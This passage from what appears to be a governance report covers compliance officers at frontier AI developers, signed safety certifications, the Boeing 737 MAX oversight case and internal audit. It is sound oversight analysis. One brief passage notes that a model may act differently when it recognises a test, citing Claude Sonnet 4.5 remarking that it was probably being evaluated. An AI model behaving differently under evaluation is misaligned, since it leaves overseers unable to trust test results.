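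| Serious breaches | The officer tells the board | The company tells the board, once it has substantiated the report |
| Reports from staff | Anonymous reports go to the officer | Staff can choose between recipients, including an executive who does not report to the officer |
| Routine updates to the board | Regular, on substantial breaches and overall trends | Quarterly, on all reports, substantiated or not |

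The changes improve things for staff. In 2025, an employee who distrusted the officer had no obvious place to send an anonymous report first, unless the report was about the officer. Anthropic (2026) also added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help those who aren't sure enough to accuse anyone.

The change to the officer's duty to the board is harder to defend. Under the 2025 text, an executive who asked the officer to keep a serious breach from the board was asking the officer to violate the policy. The 2026 text puts the duty on "we", the company as a whole, and it starts only after someone has investigated and confirmed the report. The officer also lost the general mandate to reduce catastrophic risk, which would have supported an objection to a dangerous plan that complied with every clause. In return, a risk report now needs approval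 from the board and the trust if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

Neither version sets out whom the officer reports to or who can dismiss the officer. Anthropic may have internal rules on both.

In October 2024 the post passed from one founder to another. According to AI Productivity, a technology site, Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish, who stayed on as chief technology officer, and the company was also recruiting a head of responsible scaling. Kaplan is the chief science officer, and his tasks include overseeing the development of the company's foundational models, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI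 Incident* names him among the seven founders with voting control.

A founder in this post has more standing than any hired officer. Kaplan understands the models, other managers can hardly ignore him, and he would be very hard to dismiss. But he has to check work he leads, and he holds a large stake in its success. Under the EU code of practice, the executive who supports and monitors risk management should not run research or products, so Anthropic would need someone else for that duty.

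European privacy law requires companies that handle a lot of personal data to appoint a data protection officer. In February 2023, in a case about the chipmaker X-FAB Dresden, the EU's Court of Justice held that this officer may not have another job that involves deciding why and how the company processes the data. By analogy, a Responsible Scaling Officer should not help decide which models to build.

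Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy gives some idea of how the arrangement works. Anthropic found four shortfalls, including a round of tests that staff completed three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal in every case. Somebody was evidently checking details and willing to publish the results, which few developers had done. Anthropic responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that short intervals led to rushed tests. That reason may be a good one, but when the same officer monitors the rules and proposes changes to them, the easiest way to end a breach is to relax the rule. The board has to approve changes, so directors should ask for a list of past breaches with every proposed revision.

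Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has become more flexible overall, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility its fundamental design principle. Because a more flexible policy depends more on judgment, it matters more who makes those judgments.

### Other developers

Few other companies have described a comparable post. In the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues found only a mention of a related role at G42, Cohere and Microsoft. OpenAI has had a head of preparedness since 2023, but its December 2025 advertisement for the job, which offered $555,000 plus equity, was mainly for someone to lead the tests and safeguards. In the three lines model, that is first-line work rather than an independent check. OpenAI moved the first holder, Aleksander Madry, to other research in July 2024, and nothing in its framework required the board's consent.

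The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would make such arrangements easier to compare. It would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to assess their internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. Each company would publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days.

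The audit clause uses the word "empowerment", so an auditor would have to ask whether the officer had staff, could see test results and had ever delayed anything, rather than simply confirm that the company had filled the post. But the clause sets no minimum standard. A developer whose officer reported to the head of products would face criticism in the audit report, and it could redact that criticism if it had grounds to call it a trade secret or a security risk.

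Without a protected post, a safety leader who disagrees with the company may have little choice but to leave. In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. He objected to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear, and wanted precautions closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, had already left, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

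OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Robinson's essay is one person's judgment of the company's culture, and it doesn't show that OpenAI broke a particular rule. But probably few people knew better how the company's reports compared with its tests. Robinson was not a compliance officer. An officer with a duty to brief the safety committee could have raised the same criticism with directors a dozen launches earlier. Even without such an officer, a committee can require its chair to interview every senior safety employee who leaves, without a manager present.

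### Evidence from banks

Banks have employed chief risk officers since the 1990s, so researchers can compare those that gave the officer a strong position with those that didn't. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), scored 74 large American banking groups on the strength of their risk management in each year from 1995 to 2010. The score reflected whether the group had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also reflected the experience and activity of the board's risk committee.

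Banks with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and smaller losses on the worst days for their shares. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses and higher profits relative to assets in the next. It is hard to know how much of this the officers caused. A cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and lend carefully, in which case other banks would gain little by copying the pay.

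Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), found that American banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and profits during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or another manager. The usual measures of good governance made little difference or were associated with worse results. Here too, the reporting line may not have caused the difference, and shareholders' returns are a poor measure of the danger to everyone else.

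*The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, reports that large banks increased their holdings of new and risky derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. They explain this partly by traders taking more risk once someone else was responsible for controlling it, and partly by the officers seeing their job as raising profits for a given level of risk. Researchers at an AI developer could easily come to rely on a compliance officer as the traders relied on risk officers.

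The studies support giving the officer high standing and a line to the board, but they give little reason to expect the title alone to achieve much. The kind of risk they cover also shows up in prices every day, while nobody has a comparable measure of whether an AI developer is running a greater risk of catastrophe this year than last.

Silicon Valley Bank is the usual example of what happens when the post is empty. Its chief risk officer stopped doing the job in April 2022, and the bank didn't appoint a successor until the end of December. Over those months rising interest rates cut the value of its long-term bonds. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the next day regulators closed the bank, which had $209 billion in assets.

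The vacancy probably did less damage than the story suggests. The bank had bought most of the bonds while it still had a risk officer, and according to the Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, it had exceeded its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers dealt with one breach by changing the assumptions in the model that measured it. The board's risk committee met 18 times that year, up from seven the year before, so the directors had apparently noticed that something was wrong, but they had no one with the standing to tell them that the new assumptions were unsound. A board safety committee should name a deputy in advance and treat a long vacancy as a reason to postpone risky releases.

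### Is one accountable person a good idea?

The basic argument for appointing a senior compliance officer is that someone responsible for the whole procedure has a reason to find the gaps between teams. Directors also know whom to question, and employees have someone to report problems to.

Critics reply that the officer will become a scapegoat. After an accident, the company can dismiss the officer, announce that it has dealt with the problem and leave the executives who set the schedule in place. This is a serious danger if the officer can only advise. The British approach reduces it, because the firm must name the executive responsible for each activity as well as the person who monitors it. Written objections help too, because they show who gave a warning and who made the decision.

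A subtler danger is capture, meaning that the officer comes to see things as management does. This can happen without bribery, since the officer eats lunch with the model teams, owns shares in the company, and may hope to run one of those teams later. Pernell and her colleagues describe officers who were not captured but shared the traders' goals from the start. The committee can reduce this risk by setting the officer's pay, keeping it free of bonuses for launches, and asking internal audit to check the officer's work. A fixed term of several years would also help, provided the committee can still dismiss an incompetent officer early.

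The argument over personal liability is more evenly balanced. An officer who faces a penalty can refuse more credibly, because "I would be personally liable for that" is harder to argue with than "I think that's unwise." But officers have some reason to fear liability. The US Treasury pursued Thomas Haider, the former compliance chief of the money transfer company MoneyGram, for failing to cut off agents whom he had reason to suspect of fraud. In 2017 he agreed to pay $250,000 and to stay out of compliance work at money transfer companies for three years. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had breached, and its security chief, Timothy Brown. A judge dismissed most of the claims the next year and the agency dropped the rest in November 2025, so Brown spent two years defending himself against a case that led to no penalty.

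Good candidates for a safety post at an AI developer are scarce, because they need to understand the tests and be willing to oppose people who can offer them better jobs. The threat of liability for every accident would drive many of them away, and could lead those who remain to object to everything or avoid learning things they would have to act on.

Penalties for a senior compliance officer should depend on the officer's conduct. Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, received three years' probation in 2023 for hiding a data breach from federal investigators, and an honest officer has little to fear from that precedent. A test of whether the officer took reasonable steps, like Britain's, also removes the reward for ignorance, because an officer who fails to ask questions has not taken reasonable steps. Delaware's duty of oversight punishes only bad faith, so a developer that wants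 a stronger incentive can write one into the officer's contract, for example by reclaiming past bonuses if the officer concealed a breach. In return, the developer should offer insurance for legal costs and a rule that only the board safety committee can dismiss the officer.

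## Safety certifications signed inside the company

Even a well-protected compliance officer can't watch every test. The officer depends on what the testing teams report, the chief executive depends on the officer, and the directors depend on both. If each of them signs a statement about what they pass on, a director can later find out who vouched for a test and what they said about it. American executives have signed such statements about company accounts since 2002. Neither the accord nor SB 53 calls for signed statements about AI safety.

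### From the testing team to the chief executive

Suppose a release at the fictional developer depends on twelve units. Eight test the model for dangerous abilities, and the other four run the filter, protect the model from theft, monitor customers and handle incidents. The signatures build up in three steps.

1. Each unit finishes its work and checks its own records. Its head signs a sub-certification, which lists the tests or checks the unit ran, the version of the model it ran them on, and anything it left out.
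2. The compliance officer makes sure that all twelve statements have arrived, compares them with the release file and asks about every exception. The officer then signs a certification covering the whole framework.
3. The chief executive reads the officer's certification, questions the officer and the head of research, and signs a statement to the board. If a law or a settlement requires it, the chief executive also signs one to a regulator.

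Each signer knows less about the tests than the signer one level down. The head of the biological weapons team can state that the volunteers had eight hours with the model, but the chief executive can state only that the team's head signed a statement saying so and that nobody reported a problem. A chief executive who repeats the team's claim as if it were first-hand knowledge misleads the board, even if the claim is true.

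Exceptions also tend to lose detail as they are reported up the company. An employee may write "We cut the session from eight hours to three because the launch moved," the officer's summary may call this "minor deviations," and the chief executive's letter may leave it out. The simplest remedy is to attach every exception to every later statement, in the words of the person who reported it.

Most listed companies already collect signatures this way for their accounts. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports a survey of 102 companies, of which 92% collect sub-certifications every quarter and one in four collect them from more than 50 people. About two-thirds send every signer the same questionnaire, and most allow two weeks or less to return it. Only 3% require signers to take regular training. At 38%, the audit committee hears nothing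 about the results at its quarterly meeting.

Many respondents said the process had rarely or never turned up a concern that needed a closer look. Their controls may be good, but a head of testing who gets the same form as the head of sales, and a week to return it, has little reason to think hard before signing.

### "To my knowledge" and "in all material respects"

Lawyers seldom let an executive sign an unqualified statement of fact, and the qualifiers they add can change its meaning. Suppose compliance staff found that the customer still had unfiltered access after the 30 days ran out and ended it before the quarter closed, but the head of research, who has to sign for the quarter, never heard about it.

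| Wording | Could the head of research truthfully sign it? |
|---|---|
| "Every exemption ended on time." | No |
| "To my knowledge, every exemption ended on time." | Yes, because nobody mentioned the late one |
| "Exemptions followed the policy in all material respects." | Arguably, if the customer asked the model for nothing dangerous |
| "I know of no material breach that we have not corrected." | Yes, even after hearing the whole story |

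In a board paper, a busy director would probably read all four as the same reassurance.

The phrase "to my knowledge" protects an honest signer from blame for something that colleagues hid, but it also protects a signer who deliberately didn't ask. In the first criminal test of the accounting certifications, prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the health care company HealthSouth. Law Journal Newsletters' *Compliance Hotline* (2004) reports that a federal court in Alabama upheld the law, finding that phrases such as "fairly presents, in all material respects" told executives clearly enough what they were responsible for. But prosecutors still had to prove that Scrushy knew about the fraud. Five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to it, but his lawyers argued that subordinates had deceived him, and the jury acquitted him in 2005. In 2009, a judge in a shareholder suit,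 where the standard of proof is lower, concluded that he had known and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

A board can narrow the loophole by requiring the words "after reasonable inquiry" or, better, a description of the inquiry. Someone can then check a statement such as "I asked each of the eight testing teams which version they used."

The term "material" is harder to adapt. In accounting, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of profit. Nobody has a similar measure for safety tests. One missing test out of twelve might seem minor, but not if it was the test for biological weapons. The board should therefore decide in advance what always counts as material, such as a required test that staff skipped or ran on the wrong version of the model, or a safeguard that was off for any customer without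 a current exemption.

The board can remove the materiality threshold for the worst conduct. Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 law on company accounts, requires signers to tell the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud by managers "whether or not material". A developer could similarly require signers to report any attempt to alter a test result, however minor.

### Signatures that laws and settlements require

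| Source of the duty | Who signs | What they certify | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Chief executive and finance chief | The accounts are fair, and they have evaluated the controls | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Facebook privacy order (2019) | Chief executive and compliance officers | The privacy programme complies | Federal Trade Commission |
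| Health care integrity agreements | Managers of departments, and the directors | The department complies, and the compliance programme is effective | The company and the health department's inspector general |
| Justice Department policy (2022) | Chief executive and chief compliance officer | The compliance programme is effective | Justice Department |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | The developer complies, with an account of the remaining risk | California's attorney general |

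Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom that the companies' leaders said they knew nothing about. Section 302, titled *Corporate responsibility for financial reports* in the U.S. Code, requires the top two executives to certify every quarterly and annual report. They must state that, based on their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact. They must also state that they designed the company's controls so that important information reaches them, and that they evaluated those controls within the 90 days before the report. This makes ignorance a weaker excuse, because the executives have vouched for the system that was supposed to inform them.

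Section 404 also requires management to report each year on its controls over the accounts, and at larger companies an outside auditor must give an opinion on the same controls. Section 906 requires a shorter certificate, and an executive who wilfully signs a false one can go to prison for up to 20 years (FindLaw, *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*).

A developer could copy section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act immediately. Section 404 would be harder to copy, because managers and auditors need a shared standard, like the one accountants have, for judging whether a control is good enough. The six signatories of the accord have agreed to meet regularly to write shared standards, but so far only each company's internal standards have a deadline.

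#### Facebook's privacy order

The Federal Trade Commission required Facebook, now Meta, to certify its privacy compliance after accusing it of deceiving users about who could see their data. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), Mark Zuckerberg and the designated compliance officers must certify every quarter that the company's privacy programme complies in all material respects, and once a year that the company complies with the whole order. The majority of FTC commissioners (2019) explained that Zuckerberg and the officers must certify independently so that none of them can avoid responsibility by relying on another's signature.

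The order strongly protects the people who oversee these signatures from dismissal. Meta can remove a compliance officer only if a majority of the board's privacy committee agrees, which is a clearer rule than the one in the EU's Digital Services Act. Zuckerberg can't dismiss the committee's members on his own, because that takes two-thirds of the votes, more than he controls. The two-thirds requirement doesn't apply to the rest of Meta's board.

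The order is weaker on what he must do before signing. He may rely "solely" on his personal knowledge, sub-certifications from the staff who run the programme, and summaries of privacy reviews and serious incidents. He therefore has specific documents to read each quarter, but he doesn't have to look further. If the staff overlook a problem and the summaries omit it, he can still sign in good faith.

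Facebook must also collect a yearly self-certification from the outside developers who use its data, and cut off any who don't provide one. Because a customer's promise alone is weak evidence, Facebook has to check these developers with manual reviews, automated scans and yearly tests. The invented AI developer could ask its three exempted drug companies for a similar yearly certification, and continue to review what they ask the model.

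The commissioners disagreed about whether these requirements would matter. Rohit Chopra, who voted against the settlement, wrote in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019) that Facebook could still decide how much data to harvest "as long as it creates a paper trail". He noted that the earlier violations had taken place while an outside firm, PricewaterhouseCoopers, was assessing the company's privacy policies. Christine Wilson, who voted in favour, said in December 2019 that the sign-offs were already focusing the minds of managers and employees (Brody and Larson, 2019, *FTC Democrat Tells States*). She was defending her own vote, and nobody had yet had to sign anything, because the order took effect in April 2020 and the certifications started more than a year after that.

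In 2023 the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* alleged that Facebook had failed to build an effective privacy programme, citing an outside assessor who found in 2021 that "substantial additional work" was necessary. The assessor's report covers a period before the first certification fell due, so it doesn't show that anyone signed a false one. Meta's lawyer told the FTC in 2024 that the company vigorously disputes the allegations. According to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026), Meta was still asking a court in April 2026 to stop the case.

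The FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing any new product until the outside assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps, apparently because the commission had concluded that an executive's signature was not enough.

#### Managers who sign for their own departments

A health care company that settles allegations of cheating government insurance programmes often has to sign a corporate integrity agreement. According to HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs*, the company takes on a list of duties, and the health department's inspector general agrees not to seek its exclusion from those programmes. Exclusion would bankrupt many health care companies.

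HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2026) with Modern Nuclear, a health care company, requires the president, the chief executive and any other managers the inspector general selects to certify every year that their own departments comply. Each manager signs "to the best of my knowledge", but must also confirm that they have been trained, accept that compliance is part of their job, and acknowledge that the government relies on the statement. Managers must draw on evidence such as their department's figures and conversations with staff, and list any exceptions in writing below the certification. A manager who can't sign must explain why.

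Each year the directors also adopt and sign a resolution that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe the compliance programme is effective, or they explain in writing why they can't. The inspector general can demand the material they relied on. Clauses in some agreements, collected in Law Insider's *Common use of Management Certifications Clause in Contracts*, also require the company to set out which reports a manager must review and which sub-certifications they must obtain before signing.

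This is the best of the five models for a developer to copy, because the person who runs the team signs for the biological weapons test. It also gives managers an honourable way to refuse, which matters because most people will sign if their only other choice is to resign.

#### The Justice Department's policy of 2022

In March 2022 Kenneth Polite, head of the US Justice Department's criminal division and a former compliance officer, announced that chief executives and chief compliance officers would have to certify their compliance programmes when companies settled criminal cases. The mining and trading company Glencore accepted such a clause in its plea agreement on foreign bribery that May, according to Law360 (2022). The department said it wanted to give compliance officers more power inside their companies. Critics replied that officers would face unfair personal liability and good candidates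 would turn the job down.

Both effects are plausible. An officer who has to sign in three months can tell the chief executive, "I can't sign this unless you hire more testers." But the officer is also promising that a whole programme works, which is much harder to know than whether staff ran a test. Law360, which supports the policy, advises companies to choose a written standard first, test how controls operate in practice, collect sub-certifications throughout the business, and have internal audit or a similar team test the result. An officer who can't get those things has good grounds to refuse to sign.

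#### SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required the chief technology officer or a more senior executive to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of a release and every year after that. An early version required the executive to sign under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed this after the industry objected.

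The bill's final text required the signer to assess the harms the model could cause or help to cause, and the risk that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent them even if staff followed it. The statement also had to describe how the signer had verified compliance, including the material reviewed and the tests performed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. SB 53, which he signed a year later, left out the signature requirement.

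### A sample certification for a model release

The compliance officer of the invented developer might send the board safety committee the following statement before the launch.

> **Certification for the release of Model M, build 412**
>
> Our framework requires eight tests for dangerous abilities before a release, and staff ran all eight on build 412, the build we will release. Annex A gives each result and the name of the person who signed for it. In the biological weapons test, volunteers using the model completed 27% more steps than volunteers using a search engine. This exceeds our 20% limit, so the framework requires a filter on dangerous requests. The filter is on for every customer except the three in Annex B, whose exemptions end in 30 days. In our last test it blocked 1,964 of 2,000 dangerous requests. Three teams reported exceptions, and Annex C contains their unedited explanations.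 One of them, the cybersecurity team, had time for only half of its planned attempts to draw out the model's abilities. I read all twelve unit statements and compared the build number in each test log with the release file, but I reran none of the tests. I do not certify that the model is safe, because our tests may have missed abilities or behaviour that will appear in use. I know that the directors will rely on this statement, and if I learn that any part of it is wrong, I will tell the chair within one day.

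The chief executive's statement can be much shorter: "I have read the compliance officer's certification and its annexes. I know of nothing that makes them misleading. I have not asked anyone to change a result, a statement or an exception, and I know of no manager who has." The chief executive can know whether the last sentence is true without understanding biology.

Every claim in the draft concerns something that a person did or a record that another person can inspect. An auditor can look up the build number and count the exempted customers. "The model is safe" is harder to check because it covers everything that millions of users might get the model to do. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by drawing it out once. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may have used poor prompts or stopped too early. Testing how a model will behave is harder still, since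 it may act differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during evaluations that it was probably in one.

Claims of judgment, such as "the filter is adequate", fall between these extremes. An officer can sign one if the statement gives the standard and the reasons. The 36 sampled requests that got past the filter are more useful to a director than the word "adequate".

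Companies may resist paragraph 6 because plaintiffs could quote it after an accident. But without it, readers are more likely to treat a list of completed tests as a promise about the model, which leaves the developer worse off if the model causes harm.

### When twelve statements are wrong together

Suppose each of the twelve unit statements is 95% likely to be right, and that an error in one has nothing to do with an error in another. The chance that all twelve are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself twelve times:

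0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

The compliance officer's summary is true only if every unit's statement is true, so it is wrong almost half the time even though each unit is careful. For the summary to be right 95% of the time, each unit would have to be right about 99.6% of the time.

Independent errors are fairly easy to catch. If one of the twelve statements is wrong and the officer picks three at random to check thoroughly, the chance of finding the error is 25%. Over several releases, the officer will probably find the careless unit.

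Now suppose the eight testing teams run the model through the same software, which has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw. For example, it might cut the model off before it finishes long tasks, so that every team underestimates what the model can do. All eight statements are right if the software is sound and wrong if it is flawed. The other four units remain independent, so the chance that all twelve statements are right rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which looks like an improvement.

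If errors were independent, the chance that eight or more statements are wrong at once would be about one in 60 million. With the shared software it is one in 20. The officer also has no inconsistent results to act as a warning, and eight consistent ones look like strong confirmation. Rerunning tests with the same software will only repeat the mistake, however many the officer checks, but rerunning a single test with different software could expose it.

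A certification should list the tools, data and assumptions that several teams share, and each should have one person who signs for it. Otherwise every team head can truthfully say that their team used the company's standard software, even though nobody has vouched for that software.

### Boeing engineers who signed for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised some of an aircraft manufacturer's engineers to check that designs meet its rules and sign on its behalf. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in this system. The transport department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had at first let Boeing handle 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX. By November 2016 the FAA had handed over 79 of 91.

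As with the flawed test software, a shared assumption affected this process for the software that later pushed down the noses of two aircraft. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. The US House transport committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. At least four of the authorised engineers knew about the session, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Any analysis that used the four-second figure could be wrong about the danger even if its reasoning was otherwise correct.

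Boeing also changed the software after assessing it. *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (Gates, 2019), in The Seattle Times, reported that Boeing told the FAA in its assessment that the software could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but the version on the aircraft could move it by 2.5 degrees. An AI developer makes the same mistake when it certifies a model based on tests of an earlier build.

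In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing paid the engineers' salaries and set the schedule that an objection would delay. Testers at an AI developer would sign certifications under the same conditions, and would often own shares in the company as well.

The comparison has limits. Aviation authorities in several countries had relied on company engineers for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation can work. Boeing's engineers also had detailed government rules to check against, whereas an AI developer writes most of its own rules. The most worrying feature of the Boeing case is that company signatures replaced a government check. The FAA took back the final sign-off on each new 737 MAX in 2019 and began to return part of that work to Boeing only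 in September 2025. AI developers face no comparable government check, but a legislature could make the same mistake by accepting a company's signed statement instead of creating a government check.

### Does signing make companies more careful?

Researchers have studied Sarbanes-Oxley most closely, and some findings are discouraging. Sarah Rice and David Weber, in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), looked at companies that had to correct their published accounts because of weak controls. Only about a third had reported the weakness while the accounts were wrong, and the share fell over time. The rest had told investors their controls worked, and in many cases an outside auditor had agreed.

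In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu found that, among companies that had to correct their accounts, those that had kept quiet about weak controls were no more likely to be penalized. Lawsuits and management departures were more common at companies that had disclosed the weaknesses beforehand. One possible reason is that an earlier admission makes it harder for executives to claim that they didn't know. The head of a testing team who sees a colleague lose a bonus for honestly reporting an exception will also learn that it is safer to keep quiet. The board safety committee should ask to see how the company treated people who reported exceptions.

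Signers may also move their misconduct to areas the certificate doesn't cover. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys, in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), found that after 2002 companies used fewer accounting tricks to improve their reported profits but did more to change the business itself, for example by cutting research spending to reach a target. A developer that certifies only its public releases might similarly take more risks with models it uses internally, such as the one in the Hugging Face breach.

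The studies of corrected accounts are biased because they include only companies where something went wrong and miss the errors that a nervous finance chief fixed before signing. Corrections by American listed companies peaked at about 1,800 in 2006, shortly after the new reports on controls began, and fell below 500 by 2019. That pattern fits the view that signing at first forced companies to find old errors and later helped prevent new ones. Stricter audits and a shrinking number of listed companies probably also explain part of the fall.

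The best argument for certification is that it makes someone ask a question on a particular day. The OpenAI executives who received two employees' warning before the Hugging Face breach could reply that testing had to move fast, and then do nothing. If one of them had owed the board a signed statement that week about the monitoring of internal tests, that executive would have had to mention the warning, fix the problem or sign something misleading. Mentioning the warning or fixing the problem would have helped, and a misleading statement would at least have left a record.

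A certification addressed to the board has become more useful as a record in Delaware since SB 21, because shareholders can usually inspect board papers but not emails. Directors gain some protection from the certification, as they may rely in good faith on an officer's report, but each exception attached to it is also a warning that they can't later claim to have missed. Some lawyers will therefore advise a company to keep the exceptions out of the board's papers, so the board's policy should require managers to include them.

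## Internal audit, outside auditors and vendor certificates

The compliance officer who certified Model M reran none of the tests, and the chief executive only read the officer's work. A director who wants to know whether the statement is true needs somebody to check it against the records and try to prove it wrong. Internal or outside auditors can do this.

### How an audit tests a certification

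A year after the launch, the fictional developer's internal auditors pick two claims from the compliance officer's certifications to check. One is that every exemption from the filter ended on time. The other is that the filter blocked 1,964 of 2,000 dangerous requests. The officer had accepted both without checking them, and an error in either could let someone get dangerous help.

For the first claim they need a list of the year's exemptions. They take it from the filter's logs, because a list from compliance staff would omit any exemption that nobody had reported. The logs show that 60 customers had unfiltered access at some point. They draw 25 of these customers at random and trace each one to a signed request, an end date and the log entry that shows the filter back on.

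A random sample finds common faults more reliably than rare ones. If six of the 60 exemptions ran over, a sample of 25 would miss all six only about 3% of the time, but if just one ran over, the sample would miss it 58% of the time. An accountant can accept that risk because one wrong invoice in 60 rarely matters. One customer with unfiltered access for six months might matter a lot, so the auditors should check all 60, which a short program can do in minutes.

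The auditors test the second claim by repeating the work with 200 new requests they write themselves, because resending the original 2,000 would show only that the engineers had copied the result correctly. The filter blocks 170 of the new requests (85%), compared with 98% in the certification. The engineers had probably adjusted the filter until it caught the original requests.

For each finding, the auditors record what the policy requires, what they found, why it happened and what harm could follow. Then they grade its severity. A filter that misses 15% of dangerous requests gets the most severe grade, and a missing signature on an exemption that ended on time gets the least severe. Managers often argue for a lower grade, and sometimes the facts support them. The auditors should print the managers' reply in the report but decide the grade themselves.

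The head of internal audit sends the top-graded finding to the chair of the board safety committee at once and puts the rest in a quarterly report. That report should also list the claims nobody has tested, since directors may otherwise assume the auditors checked everything. After the engineers repair the filter, the auditors write another 200 requests, because the engineers have seen the first set. They close the finding only if the filter passes. Managers cannot close findings themselves, because the company would then be back to self-certification.

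### Schuett's case for internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes how an internal audit team helps a board. The chief risk officer tells the directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust the risk officer's reports.

Schuett lists several ways a developer's evaluations can mislead. Staff may never have tested for a particular ability, or laboratory results may be a poor guide to real-world use. Auditors can ask how the team chose its tests, compare them with other developers' tests, and sit in on the meetings where the people who built the model interpret the results.

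Schuett makes a similar point about promises to pause. Several frameworks commit the company to stop if its safeguards fall short, but a pause would cost so much that staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. They may follow the framework only on paper. An auditor who interviews staff has some chance of noticing this, whereas an outside reader of the published safety report has almost none. He also suggests that employees could take their concerns to internal audit, since its staff don't answer to management and employees can share confidential details with them without leaking them.

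Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But well-run companies are probably more likely to pay for good auditors, so these studies are modest evidence for setting up an internal audit team at an AI developer.

Schuett sets out three limits. The first is that audits add friction. OpenAI spent six months checking and improving GPT-4 before its release, and Schuett thinks auditors might have found flaws in the methods and added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay could also benefit the company, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak, because an auditor of safety procedures would have had little reason to check the facts in a demonstration.

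Managers can also capture auditors informally, even when the auditors report to the board. The American bank Wells Fargo had a large internal audit department while its staff opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In 2020 a bank regulator charged the former chief auditor with failing to detect the problem and raise it with the board.

The last limit is that few candidates know both auditing and AI. Schuett advises developers to train some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. This may be the hardest limit to overcome, because engineers can easily dismiss a finding from someone who has misunderstood the test. When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit team, and the SaferAI scores suggest that few had described one by 2025.

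### How a developer could build an audit team

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) turns the proposal into practical choices and divides the subjects of an audit into three levels.

| Level | What auditors might check at the fictional developer | How soon the finding goes out of date | Disruption to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the biological weapons test brings out what the model can do | Quickly | High |
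| Systems | Whether the filter, access controls and monitoring work in daily use | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right person approved each exemption and the committee heard of it | Slowest | Low |

The ratings are Gomez and colleagues' judgments, not measurements. A company in a hurry will be tempted to audit only its governance, which auditors can check from documents and interviews. Gomez and colleagues warn against this, citing Equifax, a credit reporting company that kept risk registers and incident procedures but left a known security flaw unrepaired, which hackers exploited in 2017.

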